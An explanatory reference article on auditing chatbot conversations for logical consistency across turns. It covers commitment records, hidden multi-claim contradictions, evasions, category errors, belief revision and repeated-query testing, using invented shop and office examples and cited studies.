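# Auditing large language model answers for logical consistency across turns of a conversation

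## What a consistency audit looks for in a conversation

In a consistency audit, a person or a program reads a whole conversation between a user and a chatbot and looks for contradictions, evasions and category errors in the chatbot's answers. An answer is evasive if it doesn't address what the user asked, and it makes a category error if it treats something as the wrong kind of thing. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The auditor doesn't look anything up, whereas someone doing a factuality check compares a single claim with the world, a reference text or a known answer.

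Most automatic scoring of chatbots evaluates one reply at a time. In *SKG-Eval*, a proposal for scoring whole dialogues, Shil and Samui (2026) object that a fluent, on-topic reply can still be wrong because it contradicts what the chatbot said two turns earlier. Detecting that contradiction requires reading the earlier turn as well as the reply.

### A conversation with a shop

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about delivery charges, and it replies that every order over £50 ships free. The customer fills a basket and asks what delivery will cost. The chatbot replies, "Your £60 order will cost £4 to ship." When the customer asks which statement is right, the chatbot answers that shipping depends on many factors. Finally, the customer asks who set the £50 threshold, and the chatbot says the average customer did.

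That makes four turns, where a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Shil and Samui define a turn similarly, as a prompt and a response, with an optional reference answer for scoring. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI assistants make, counts only the assistant's side, including any tools it runs before it hands control back to the user. Under both definitions, a chatbot that looks up the delivery tariff halfway through a reply is still in the same turn.

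The chatbot's first reply creates a commitment, meaning a statement that it has asserted or plainly implied and has not withdrawn. Theorists of argument have long used the word this way. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) separates the commitments that speakers openly incur by what they say in a dialogue from those that others can only infer from their background or their behaviour elsewhere. A consistency audit can consider only the open kind, so the auditor doesn't need to decide whether a language model believes anything. *Empty Commitments* uses the word more narrowly, for what an assistant undertakes to do after the turn ends, such as following up later. A consistency auditor also records statements that promise no later action, such as the shop's rule about orders over £50.

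The second reply produces a contradiction, which is a set of two or more commitments that cannot all be true. It appears only after a short inference, because one sentence states a rule about orders in general and the other gives the fee for a particular order. If every order over £50 ships free and this order comes to £60, then the fee is £0, not £4. The contradiction depends on all three statements (the rule, the total and the fee), since any two of them could be true together. For example, a £45 order could cost £4 to ship under the rule, and a £60 order could cost £4 to ship in a shop without it.

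The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. The question-answering model Macaw answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird, yes when asked whether a bird has wings, and no when asked whether a magpie has wings. A search for sentences that differ only by a "not" would miss this inconsistency.

Real models also produce contradictions of this sort. *MultiChallenge* (2025) contains 273 test conversations, 50 of which check whether a model stays consistent with its own earlier replies. In one, the model explains how to set up an e-reader and lists registering the device as the step after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later asks the model to confirm that, with the Wi-Fi working, all that is left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed, even though no reply had withdrawn the registration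 step.

Withdrawing it would have been a retraction, which means openly withdrawing or correcting an earlier commitment. Krabbe argues that a reasonable speaker must sometimes retract, for instance when someone points out an inconsistency. He cites a dialogue system by the philosopher Charles Hamblin that includes a move named "Resolve". If a speaker is committed to both a statement and its negation, the other party can use this move to require the speaker to give up one of them. The customer who asks which statement is right is in effect making this move. A reply such as "Sorry, the £4 was a mistake" would have resolved the inconsistency.

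The chatbot's reply that shipping depends on many factors is an evasion, meaning that it does not supply the information the question asked for. The customer asked the chatbot to choose between two statements and it chose neither, so it is still committed to both. The reply is on topic, may well be true, and can be read charitably as compatible with everything said before (perhaps the factors matter only below £50). If the chatbot had said that it did not know and that the customer should ask the staff, that would also be an evasion, but a declared one, and the customer would at least know to look elsewhere.

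The last reply is a category error because it ascribes a property to something of a kind that cannot have it. The average customer is a figure calculated from the records of many customers, and a figure cannot set a shop's policy. "The finance director set it" might be false, but it is not a category error, because a finance director can set a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives the example "The number two is blue", which sounds wrong in a different way from a plain falsehood such as "2 + 2 = 5". It also warns that nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a category mistake and that context matters. A shop manager who says the average customer set the threshold may mean that the shop took the average basket and rounded it up. An auditor should consider such a reading before reporting a fault, though the reply would still not answer a customer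 who asked *who* set the threshold.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor can catch all this by reading carefully, but a long conversation, or thousands of them, requires a procedure. Several recent research systems include parts of one.

An audit starts by splitting each reply into separate claims. *CIG* (2026), a method for measuring how much information a discussion gains as it goes on, gives usable rules for this. Each claim should be the smallest proposition that can be true or false by itself, and a reader should understand it without the original dialogue. The list should include both what the speaker said outright and what a listener would confidently infer, with the turn number for each claim. In the shop example, the chatbot never states the basket total outright. The words "your £60 order" presuppose it, and without that total there is no contradiction to find. Lewis, Perrault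 and colleagues (2025) instruct the claim-splitting model in *VISTA*, a system for verifying claims in dialogue, to extract such presuppositions for the same reason.

People differ somewhat in how they split replies into claims. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students go through 227 turns, which yielded 888 claims, or about four per turn. The overlap between the students' lists (claims in common divided by all the claims on either list) averaged 0.75. That is decent agreement, but the students were editing a draft list that a language model had written, and they might well have agreed less if they had started from scratch.

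Next, the auditor needs to replace pronouns, dates and other context-dependent expressions with what they stand for. "It ships free until Friday" is useless in a record until the auditor specifies which order and which Friday. Some references are hard to replace this way. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says in one claim that its brother lives out of town and in another that its brother lives in the city. In the conversation, both claims are plainly about the same brother, but they could be about two brothers when read on their own.

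The auditor then enters the claims in a record of commitments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a working record of this kind for debates, in which a claim adds an entry unless the speaker already has an equivalent one, and a retraction removes the entry. For the shop, the record would look like this.

| Turn | Commitment | Auditor's note |
|---|---|---|
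| 1 | Every order over £50 ships free | |
| 2 | The customer's order comes to £60 | Presupposed |
| 2 | Shipping the customer's order costs £4 | Clashes with the two entries above |
| 3 | Shipping costs depend on many factors | No clash, but the question was which statement is right |
| 4 | There is a £50 threshold | Presupposed; repeats part of turn 1 |
| 4 | The average customer set the threshold | Category error |

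Turn 3 lacks the second entry one might expect, a withdrawal of either the rule or the fee. By turn 4, the chatbot is again taking the threshold for granted.

The audit then compares each new claim with the record. Shil and Samui tag a property as exclusive if only one value is possible and additive if several can coexist. The delivery fee for an order is exclusive, so £0 and £4 clash, whereas "we accept cards" and "we accept bank transfers" are compatible. They also separate statements of fact from advice and hypotheticals. However, their system compares claims two at a time, and a strictly pairwise comparison can miss the shop's contradiction, which involves three entries. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model translates its answers into logical formulas, and a solver, a program for such formulas, checks whether the whole set is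 satisfiable, meaning that all of its statements could be true at once. If it is not, the solver can pick out a group of statements that conflict on their own, which in the shop would be the rule, the total and the fee. A mistake in the translation can produce a false verdict even when the solver's logic is sound.

Before reporting a clash, the auditor has to allow for changes of mind by either the chatbot or the customer. If the chatbot openly corrects the £4 fee, the auditor removes that entry and anything based on it, such as a quoted total of £64. If the customer removes an item and the basket falls to £45, a £4 fee no longer conflicts with anything. Shil and Samui describe a similar case in which a user asks the assistant to replace a coffee brand's slogan with one of nearly opposite meaning. Their system sets the old slogan aside before it looks for contradictions, because the assistant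 was only doing what the user wanted.

Comparing claims with each other does not reveal whether each question was answered, so the auditor also has to check whether each reply contains the information the user asked for. VISTA has a label for abstentions, where the assistant expresses uncertainty or declines to answer, so it can register an open evasion. A reply such as "Shipping depends on many factors" does neither, and VISTA would treat it as another claim. Shil and Samui look for six faults: failure to address the user's query, three forms of contradiction, drifting off topic, and silently forgetting an earlier constraint. Their list does not include category errors.

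Finally, the report should name the turns that conflict. Shil and Samui require that a low score come with its cause, including the subject, the earlier turn, and the type of contradiction. A reader can verify a finding like "Turns 1 and 2 conflict over the fee for a £60 order" in half a minute, which isn't possible with only a consistency score of 0.6.

### The same conversation under a factuality check

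Suppose the shop's true threshold is £75 and it charges £4 on smaller orders. Someone who checks the conversation against the shop's delivery policy will mark the rule in turn 1 false and the fee in turn 2 true. An auditor without the policy can tell that the two turns contradict each other, and so that at least one statement in them is false, but not which statement is false.

If the chatbot instead promises free shipping on the £60 order in turn 2, the factuality check finds two false answers, but the audit finds nothing wrong because the answers agree. A shop that relied on audits alone would keep promising free shipping that it does not offer. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*: a model may be internally consistent and factually incorrect.

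This check also has gaps. The reply in turn 3 is probably true, so it passes, even though it told the customer nothing new. For turn 4, the delivery policy may not mention who set the threshold, and then a checker can report only a lack of evidence.

Some systems combine the two procedures, but a consistency audit has to keep a record of everything the chatbot asserted, true or false. VISTA checks claims against both a reference document and the assistant's earlier statements, but it carries forward only verified claims and matters of opinion. Given the £75 policy, it should reject and drop the rule in turn 1, then accept the £4 fee in turn 2. It would catch the false rule, as a factuality system is meant to, but the record would then contain nothing that conflicts with the fee.

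Human judges have trouble keeping these questions apart. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds, and found that they frequently confused correctness, relevance, groundedness and consistency. The evaluators also relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This is a good reason to ask auditors about each fault separately instead of asking for one overall mark.

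### Other meanings of "consistency"

Novikova and colleagues reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of "consistency". Some authors write a definition to suit their own project, some use a very broad one, and some give none. Researchers use the term for at least three different things.

An audit can check whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues* classifies failures of this kind as cross-session inconsistency. Novikova and colleagues caution that a high "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can make a model look less consistent than it normally is.

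An audit also checks whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but on many individual questions the models switched between right and wrong answers depending on the phrasing, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) measures a similar property, the probability that a model makes the same choice under two randomly picked prompt formats, separately from whether the choice is correct.

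The third meaning concerns whether answers to *different* questions can all be true. Cheng and colleagues call this logical consistency, and a consistency audit checks for it within a single conversation. The audit can therefore miss contradictions between conversations. If the shop's chatbot quoted free delivery to half of the customers with £60 baskets and £4 to the other half, and kept to its figure each time, every one of those conversations could pass. Someone would have to ask the chatbot the same question in separate conversations to notice the difference.

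## The logic of contradiction and the limits of a factuality check

A set of statements is satisfiable if at least one possible situation makes all of them true, even if that situation is unlikely or isn't the real one. The shop's rule, basket total and delivery fee were not satisfiable together, although any two of them were.

An office chatbot could contradict itself in the same way, with three claims over several turns:

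- Everyone with a key is on the register.
- Dana has a key.
- Dana is not on the register.

The rule that everyone with a key is on the register is compatible with Dana having a key, since the register may list her. The rule is also compatible with her absence from the register, since she may have no key. And Dana could have a key without being on the register if the office doesn't list everyone who has one. But the three claims can't all be true, because the rule and Dana's having a key together imply that she is on the register. An auditor who compares the claims only two at a time will correctly find each pair consistent and miss the contradiction.

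Larger sets can contain a hidden contradiction in the same way. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for every whole number N ≥ 3 there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The paper relates the proof to graph colouring, which a staff rota can illustrate. If four people each work one of three shifts, we can claim that Ann and Ben work different shifts, and make the same claim about each of the other five pairs. Any two of the six claims can be true together, and so can any five, but all six would need a fourth shift.

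Splitting a long conversation into parts doesn't help, since each part can be consistent while the whole is not. In the worst case, every claim affects the verdict. He and colleagues describe a chain of yes-or-no values in which each claim makes a value either the same as the one before it or the opposite, and a last claim makes the final value equal to the first. The chain is consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even, so an auditor who misreads one claim reaches the wrong verdict on the whole chain.

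Comparing pairs can also produce false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that a program that rejects a text whenever any pair of claims looks inconsistent becomes more likely to reject it as the number of claims grows. Thirty claims make 435 pairs. If the program had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each compatible pair, it would raise at least one false alarm in nearly 99% of consistent 30-claim conversations.

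### What an inconsistent set proves

If a set of statements is inconsistent, at least one of them is false, because they cannot all be true in any possible situation, including the real one.

Sometimes the auditor can conclude more, because the number of false statements in the chatbot's record is at least the smallest number whose removal would make the rest satisfiable. The true statements are all true together in the real world, so they are satisfiable, and removing every false statement would leave only them.

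This number can be lower than the number of contradictions. Suppose the chatbot adds that Eli has a key and that Eli is not on the register. There are now two contradictions, but dropping the rule resolves both, so the auditor has still proved only one error. If the chatbot also says that the office opens at 8 on Mondays and later says that it opens at 9, dropping the rule isn't enough to resolve every contradiction, so there must be at least two errors.

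He and colleagues use established terms for these ideas. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is an inconsistent group of claims that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed, such as the three claims about Dana. A *hitting set* contains at least one claim from every such group, so removing it restores consistency. Their test sets built from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking research, had an average of 4.77 minimal unsatisfiable subsets, but removing an average of 4.01 claims was enough to restore consistency. In their test sets from another collection, VitaminC, the subsets had no claims in common, so both averages were 4.05.

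The smallest repair gives a minimum number of errors, but it doesn't identify them. The rule about keys may be true, and the chatbot may have made separate errors about Dana and Eli. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard in general, though an auditor can usually do it by hand for a short conversation. Language models tend to remove too much when they attempt it in one step. He and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the largest consistent part of each VitaminC set, and it kept 62% of the claims it should have kept. When their procedure first located each conflict by asking the model about smaller groups of claims, the figure rose to 96%.

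The argument also works with probabilities. Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the chances that each of n jointly inconsistent statements is false. At least one of them is certainly false, so the probability that "the first is false, or the second is false, or …" is 1. The probability of an "or" is never greater than the sum of the probabilities of its parts, and so

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ ≥ 1.

This is a special case of a theorem by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. An inconsistent set of premises validly entails a contradiction, which has an uncertainty of 1.

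For the three claims about Dana, the average chance of error is at least one in three, so nobody can coherently be more than two-thirds sure of each. If a contradiction needs 101 statements, the average chance of error only has to be about 1%. A contradiction between a few statements is therefore much stronger evidence against each statement than one that involves many statements across a long conversation.

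### Consistent and wrong

The shop's chatbot could pass an audit with false answers, and a chatbot can pass even when all its answers are false. Suppose the office chatbot's third claim had been that Dana *is* on the register, which is consistent with the other two. If Eli has a key, Dana doesn't, and neither of them is on the register, then all three claims are false. In the same office, the chatbot that contradicted itself would at least have been right that Dana is not on the register.

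A factuality check that passed only true claims would make the audit unnecessary, because true statements are always satisfiable together. In practice, a checker usually looks for a document that supports each claim, and documents disagree. The office's security policy supports the rule, a locksmith's receipt supports the claim that Dana has a key, and last month's register supports the claim that she isn't listed, so all three claims pass. He and colleagues describe this problem in systems that write answers from retrieved passages, where each passage may be relevant to the question but the passages support incompatible answers.

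### Questions that nobody can answer yet

An audit is most useful where a factuality check is impossible. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made this case for models whose decisions people can't verify, because the model is better than any human at the task or because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. Their method starts from a rule about how the correct answers to related questions must be related. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group. If the model doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though nobody can tell which.

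In one test, Fluri and colleagues gave models 175 questions about future events, each paired with its negation. One pair asked for the probability that more than half of the US Senate would be women in 2035 and, separately, the probability that half or fewer would be. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and a sum off by more than 0.2 counted as a strong violation. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 52.6% of the pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. Much newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are out of date, but the reasoning still holds. If a model's two probabilities sum to 1.3, at least one of them is off by 0.15 or more, whatever the right probability is.

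Passing the test proves little, because a program that answered "50%" to every question would always pass and be useless as a forecaster. Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent by instructing them to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell to 2.9% on negated questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrased ones. This was one small experiment, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect training a model to pass a particular consistency check to make it more consistent in general.

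### The paradox of the preface

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that a speaker should never hold inconsistent commitments. Suppose an author believes each of the 100 statements in their new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one will contain some too. The author now has 101 beliefs that can't all be true. Each looks reasonable, and it would be arrogant to drop the one in the preface.

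The author's position looks sensible when we put numbers to it. Suppose each of the 100 statements independently has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that the book contains at least one error, so the preface is probably right. The chances of error across the 101 beliefs sum to about 1.37, which satisfies the inequality above.

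Makinson's own answer in 1965, which he called tentative, was that each belief can be rational by itself without the whole set being rational. The example establishes only that each belief is rational by itself. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome implication that an author who wants a rational *set* of beliefs has to change some of them. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes the same difficulty as a duty to give up what one has a right to keep.

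Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve the preface paradox. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson examines the step from believing several statements separately to believing their conjunction. He finds this step unreliable when the beliefs are uncertain, but partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. In the example, the loss is the fall from 99% for each statement to 37% for all of them together. He also accepts that a person can be both rational and inconsistent. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* is stricter. It allows a person to rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one they know to be inconsistent. This would rule out the author's preface, since the author can see the conflict.

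It would be a mistake for an auditor to report a chatbot for making many claims and adding that some of them are probably wrong. The warning is useful to the user, and removing it would make the conversation more consistent but less honest. (A notice that answers *may* contain errors doesn't contradict anything, since it would be true even if there were no errors.) This defence doesn't apply to the three claims about Dana. The author can be 99% sure of every statement in the book because the conflict is spread over 101 beliefs, but nobody can be 99% sure of each of three statements that can't all be true.

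### How to take something back

A chatbot that has contradicted itself should retract something, and the theory of belief revision describes what a proper retraction involves. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, the author of the preface paradox, published the standard version in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on a set of beliefs K. *Expansion*, written K + p, adds the statement p and removes nothing. *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes p along with whatever else has to go so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. *Revision*, written K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. Revision combines the other two operations:

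K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

In other words, the speaker first makes room for the new statement by giving up its negation, and then adds it.

The set K contains everything that follows logically from the beliefs in it. No real person believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what someone is *committed* to believing. An auditor's record of commitments is narrower, because it doesn't include every logical consequence.

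Suppose the office chatbot has said that everyone with a key is on the register and that Dana has a key. The user replies, "I have the register here, and Dana isn't on it." If the chatbot simply agrees, it has expanded its commitments, and they are now inconsistent. To revise them, it must stop implying that Dana is on the register by giving up the rule, the claim that she has a key, or both.

AGM requires the speaker to give up as little as possible, but that doesn't settle which claim to withdraw here. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the chatbot might keep the rule and withdraw the claim about Dana's key. If neither is more entrenched, a standard form of contraction keeps only what the best options have in common. The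 chatbot would then stop asserting either claim and could say that at least one of them was wrong.

This gives the auditor a way to recognise a retraction that is too small. If the chatbot says "Sorry, Dana isn't on the register" but doesn't withdraw the rule or the key, the contradiction remains, because together they still imply that she is on the register. A retraction can also be too large. If the chatbot withdraws everything it has said about the office, including the address, it gives up claims that played no part in the contradiction.

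Parts of AGM are controversial, and two of the disputes matter for audits. One is over the *recovery* postulate, which requires that if a speaker gives up a belief and later accepts it again, everything they lost with it comes back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. They should accept this without believing again that she had both a son and a daughter. Similarly, an auditor shouldn't restore every old detail to the record when a chatbot reasserts a general claim.

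The other dispute is about the *success* postulate for revision, which requires the speaker to accept every new statement. A chatbot that followed this postulate would have to accept any falsehood a user insisted on. Later versions of the theory, which the encyclopedia calls non-prioritised, allow the speaker to reject the new statement and keep the old ones, which also keeps the speaker consistent.

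### Contradictions that go away on a closer reading

AGM does not explicitly represent time, and many apparent contradictions come from leaving time out. Dana can be absent from the register on Monday and on it by Friday, and a chatbot that correctly reports her status on each day has nothing to retract. If the chatbot gives no date and nothing in the conversation suggests one, the user can't tell that anything has changed, and the auditor should at least report the answers as unclear.

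A change of premises can also look like a contradiction, as when the shop's customer takes an item out of the basket. In *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965), Adams studies a related problem with "if" sentences. Textbook logic allows the absurd inference from "Dana's key will open the door tomorrow" to "if someone changes the lock tonight, Dana's key will open the door tomorrow". Adams argues that such inferences go wrong when learning the "if" part would force the speaker to withdraw one of the original premises. The auditor allows for changed premises when the user removes an assumption, but not when the chatbot drops one without telling the user.

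Words with more than one meaning are harder to deal with. "Key" might mean a metal key in one turn and an access card in the next, and an office may have one register for visitors and another for keyholders. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrased questions by hand but still warn that some pairs might plausibly describe different events. Inconsistencies can also reflect different levels of detail, as He and colleagues note. For example, one answer might put "about 50" people on the register and another 52. But an auditor who invents a new meaning for every conflict will never find a contradiction. The auditor can reasonably ask whether the user could have known, at the time, that the chatbot had switched meanings.

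Finally, many rules have unstated exceptions. If "everyone with a key is on the register" only describes what normally happens, Dana may simply be an exception, and all three claims can be true together. Logicians call this reasoning *defeasible* or *non-monotonic*, because a new fact can defeat a conclusion without making any of the premises false. They have found it hard to formalise, and Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* presents cases that he says all the theories of the time, including his own, tended to handle incorrectly. An auditor can't rely on a standard test, but can look at how the chatbot stated the rule. If it said "everyone, without exception", or if the user relied on the rule and the chatbot mentioned exceptions only after someone pointed out the conflict, the auditor should report the conflict.

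### Asking the same question again

Like an audit, repeating a question requires no outside source, but it only compares answers to one question. The office chatbot might say ten times out of ten that Dana has a key, and this would not expose the conflict with its other two claims.

The lower bound on errors also applies when the answers differ. If ten answers to a true-or-false question split seven to three, at least three are wrong, because at least three must be removed for the rest to agree. The seven could still be the wrong ones. If all ten agree, the lower bound is zero.

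Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT this way. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each was true or false. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and marked an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. The table below shows the results for the ten answers to each hypothesis, with the middle row calculated by subtracting the other two from the total.

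| Ten answers to the same hypothesis | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Some correct, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The paper reports consistency of 86.8% for 2025, counting hypotheses for which all ten answers were correct or all ten were wrong. Some press coverage confused this figure with the share for which all ten were correct, about 73%. Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think*, for example, says that ChatGPT gave consistent answers only about 73% of the time.

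The unanimous wrong answers probably arose because GPT-5 mini mostly answered "true" whatever the hypothesis was. It was correct on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the articles had failed to support. Since its overall accuracy was still 80%, at most about 24% of the hypotheses can have been unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, with perfect consistency. The paper's chance-adjusted accuracy of about 60% also looks generous, because it compares the model with a coin toss.

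Cicek and colleagues note that peer review doesn't guarantee that a supported hypothesis is true or an unsupported one false, and that they formally tested only ChatGPT. They also tested a different model in each year, so comparing the years can't show how any single model changed. *Jagged competencies* ran the same prompts on the same data over fifteen weeks and found that reliability and consistency varied significantly between ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral.

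Repeating a question also misses inconsistencies that depend on its wording. Fluri and colleagues asked the models exactly the same forecasting question four times to see how much of the disagreement between paraphrases was due to randomness. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Cicek and colleagues nevertheless recommend asking the same question several times as a standard check in fields such as finance and healthcare. In their results for 2025, ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer on 27.1% of the hypotheses. Someone who had only the ten answers to each hypothesis, and not the articles, would have noticed a disagreement on 13.2% of the hypotheses, just under half of those with errors. On the other 13.9%, all ten answers were identical and wrong.

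## Category errors: philosophical accounts and language tests

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and made it well known in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his most famous example, a visitor tours a university's buildings, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way those places are organised. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* gives another of his examples, someone who thinks that team spirit is real in the same way as batters, fielders and umpires. Ryle believed that philosophers make the same mistake when they treat the mind as a separate thing alongside the body.

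In earlier work, Ryle had used stranger sentences such as "Saturday is in bed". Ofra Magidor, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on category mistakes, says it isn't entirely clear how these relate to the mistake about the mind. An auditor has to look for the two kinds of mistake differently. "Saturday is in bed" is wrong on its own, but "Where is the university?" is a sensible question from a taxi driver and reveals a mistake only because the visitor has already seen the buildings. Similarly, a chatbot might list the five directors who make up a company's board, report that all five have voted, and then say it is waiting for the board to vote. An auditor who read only the last reply would find nothing wrong.

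### What makes these sentences odd

Ryle thought that category mistakes are meaningless, and most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s seem to have agreed. He took the idea from Bertrand Russell, who avoided a paradox about sets by treating "this set is a member of itself" as meaningless. The view that category mistakes are meaningless has been the most popular account ever since, partly because they feel like nonsense.

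Magidor gives several objections to the view that category mistakes are meaningless. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is an ordinary remark if the speaker is thinking about a pen, but a category mistake if the speaker is thinking about the number two. Whether a sentence is meaningful doesn't change from one occasion to the next, so this one must be meaningful in both cases. "John dreamt that the number two is green" also makes sense, which is hard to explain if its last five words mean nothing. And on one leading theory of metaphor, listeners use the literal meaning of "the poem is pregnant" to work out its metaphorical meaning, so the sentence must have a literal meaning.

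Some philosophers therefore accept that category mistakes have a meaning but say that they are neither true nor false. This conflicts with two principles that most people would accept without thinking: a claim is true if and only if things are as claimed, and false if and only if they aren't. If "two is green" is neither true nor false, then two isn't green, because the sentence isn't true, and it's not the case that two isn't green, because the sentence isn't false. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who holds this view has to reject at least one of the principles. Some think the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") already gives a reason to do so.

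A simpler account is that "two is green" is false, because two has no colour. W. V. O. Quine dismissed the view that such sentences are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". On this account, such sentences sound odd because people shouldn't assert what is obviously false. But "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false too, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way. "The number two isn't green" would be true on this account, yet it sounds as odd as the original. Defenders can reply that it is too obvious to be worth saying. But that doesn't explain why "Either the temperature in London is green, or it is zero degrees" sounds wrong, since on this account its truth depends on the weather.

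The last account treats category mistakes as failed presuppositions. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and so does "George didn't stop smoking". In the same way, "is green" may presuppose that its subject has a colour. This explains why a category mistake is still one when negated, and why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is a strange claim but not a category mistake. In a 2013 book, Magidor argued that these presuppositions are quite specific. She says "is green" presupposes that the thing has a colour, not that it is a physical object, because a philosopher can say without oddness that afterimages are green too.

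Supporters of this account disagree about whether a failed presupposition makes a sentence false or leaves it without a truth value. They also need to explain what distinguishes category mistakes from other presupposition failures, such as "The king of France is bald." Even so, the account fits the evidence about negation and "if" sentences better than its rivals do.

### Why the choice matters to an auditor

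The shop's chatbot said that the average customer set the £50 threshold. If that sentence is false, a factuality check could in principle catch it, but the checker would probably report only a lack of evidence, as it would for the sensible claim that the finance director set the threshold.

If the sentence is meaningless or has no truth value, a factuality check has nothing to compare with the world. A test for contradictions doesn't apply directly either. No situation makes the sentence true, so the definition of a satisfiable set, read literally, would make it a contradiction on its own. But auditors look for contradictions to show that the chatbot has said something false, and this one wouldn't show that. A solver might make the opposite mistake and accept the sentence, because once a program has translated it into "A set B", nothing in the formula shows that A is a statistic.

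The presupposition account gives the auditor a statement to check. The chatbot's answer presupposes that the average customer is a person, which is an ordinary false statement however we classify the answer itself. Suppose the chatbot had also said that the average customer is a figure calculated from last year's orders. Together, the presupposition, this second statement and the rule that no figure is a person form an ordinary contradiction. The auditor has to supply the rule because people rarely state such things.

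This method can cause false alarms. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examines systems that similarly list what a user's question presupposes and fact-check each item. The fact-checking was weak and rejected too many presuppositions merely because it couldn't prove them, so the systems got worse at answering normal questions. An auditor should report a presupposition only if there is good reason to think it false.

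The mistake can also start with the user. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) notes that even models trained for the task have trouble identifying and refuting false presuppositions in questions. An earlier study it cites found that models agreed more often with false health claims when users presupposed them more strongly. If a customer asks why the average customer chose £50 and the chatbot offers a reason, the auditor should record the error but note that the customer introduced it.

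### A working classification

The classification in this table is this reference's own, made for auditing chatbot answers, and is not standard in philosophy or linguistics. All the examples are invented except the one about Yale, which is based on a real error by a language model.

| Kind of error | Example answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Property given to the wrong kind of thing | "The average household on your street moved in last March." | An average household is a statistic and can't move house |
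| Instance, part and subclass confused | "Yale is a type of Ivy League university." | Yale is one particular university, not a type of university |
| Logical property misplaced | "Your second premise is valid, so your argument is true." | Premises are true or false, and arguments are valid or invalid |
| Bodily experience claimed | "I made this soup last night and it tasted wonderful." | A language model has no body to cook or taste with |

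An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever all its premises were. A single premise has no conclusion, so it can't be valid in this sense. But in everyday speech "valid" often means "reasonable", and an auditor should accept that use in a chat about holiday plans. In a logic lesson, calling a premise valid is a serious error because the student is trying to learn the difference. A York University transcript concerns the related terms "validity" and "soundness".

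Some confusions between parts and subclasses are borderline category errors. "Toes are a kind of foot" mixes up two relations, but someone could call it simply false. It belongs in the table mainly because the same follow-up question, "Do you mean a kind of foot or a part of one?", will expose the confusion.

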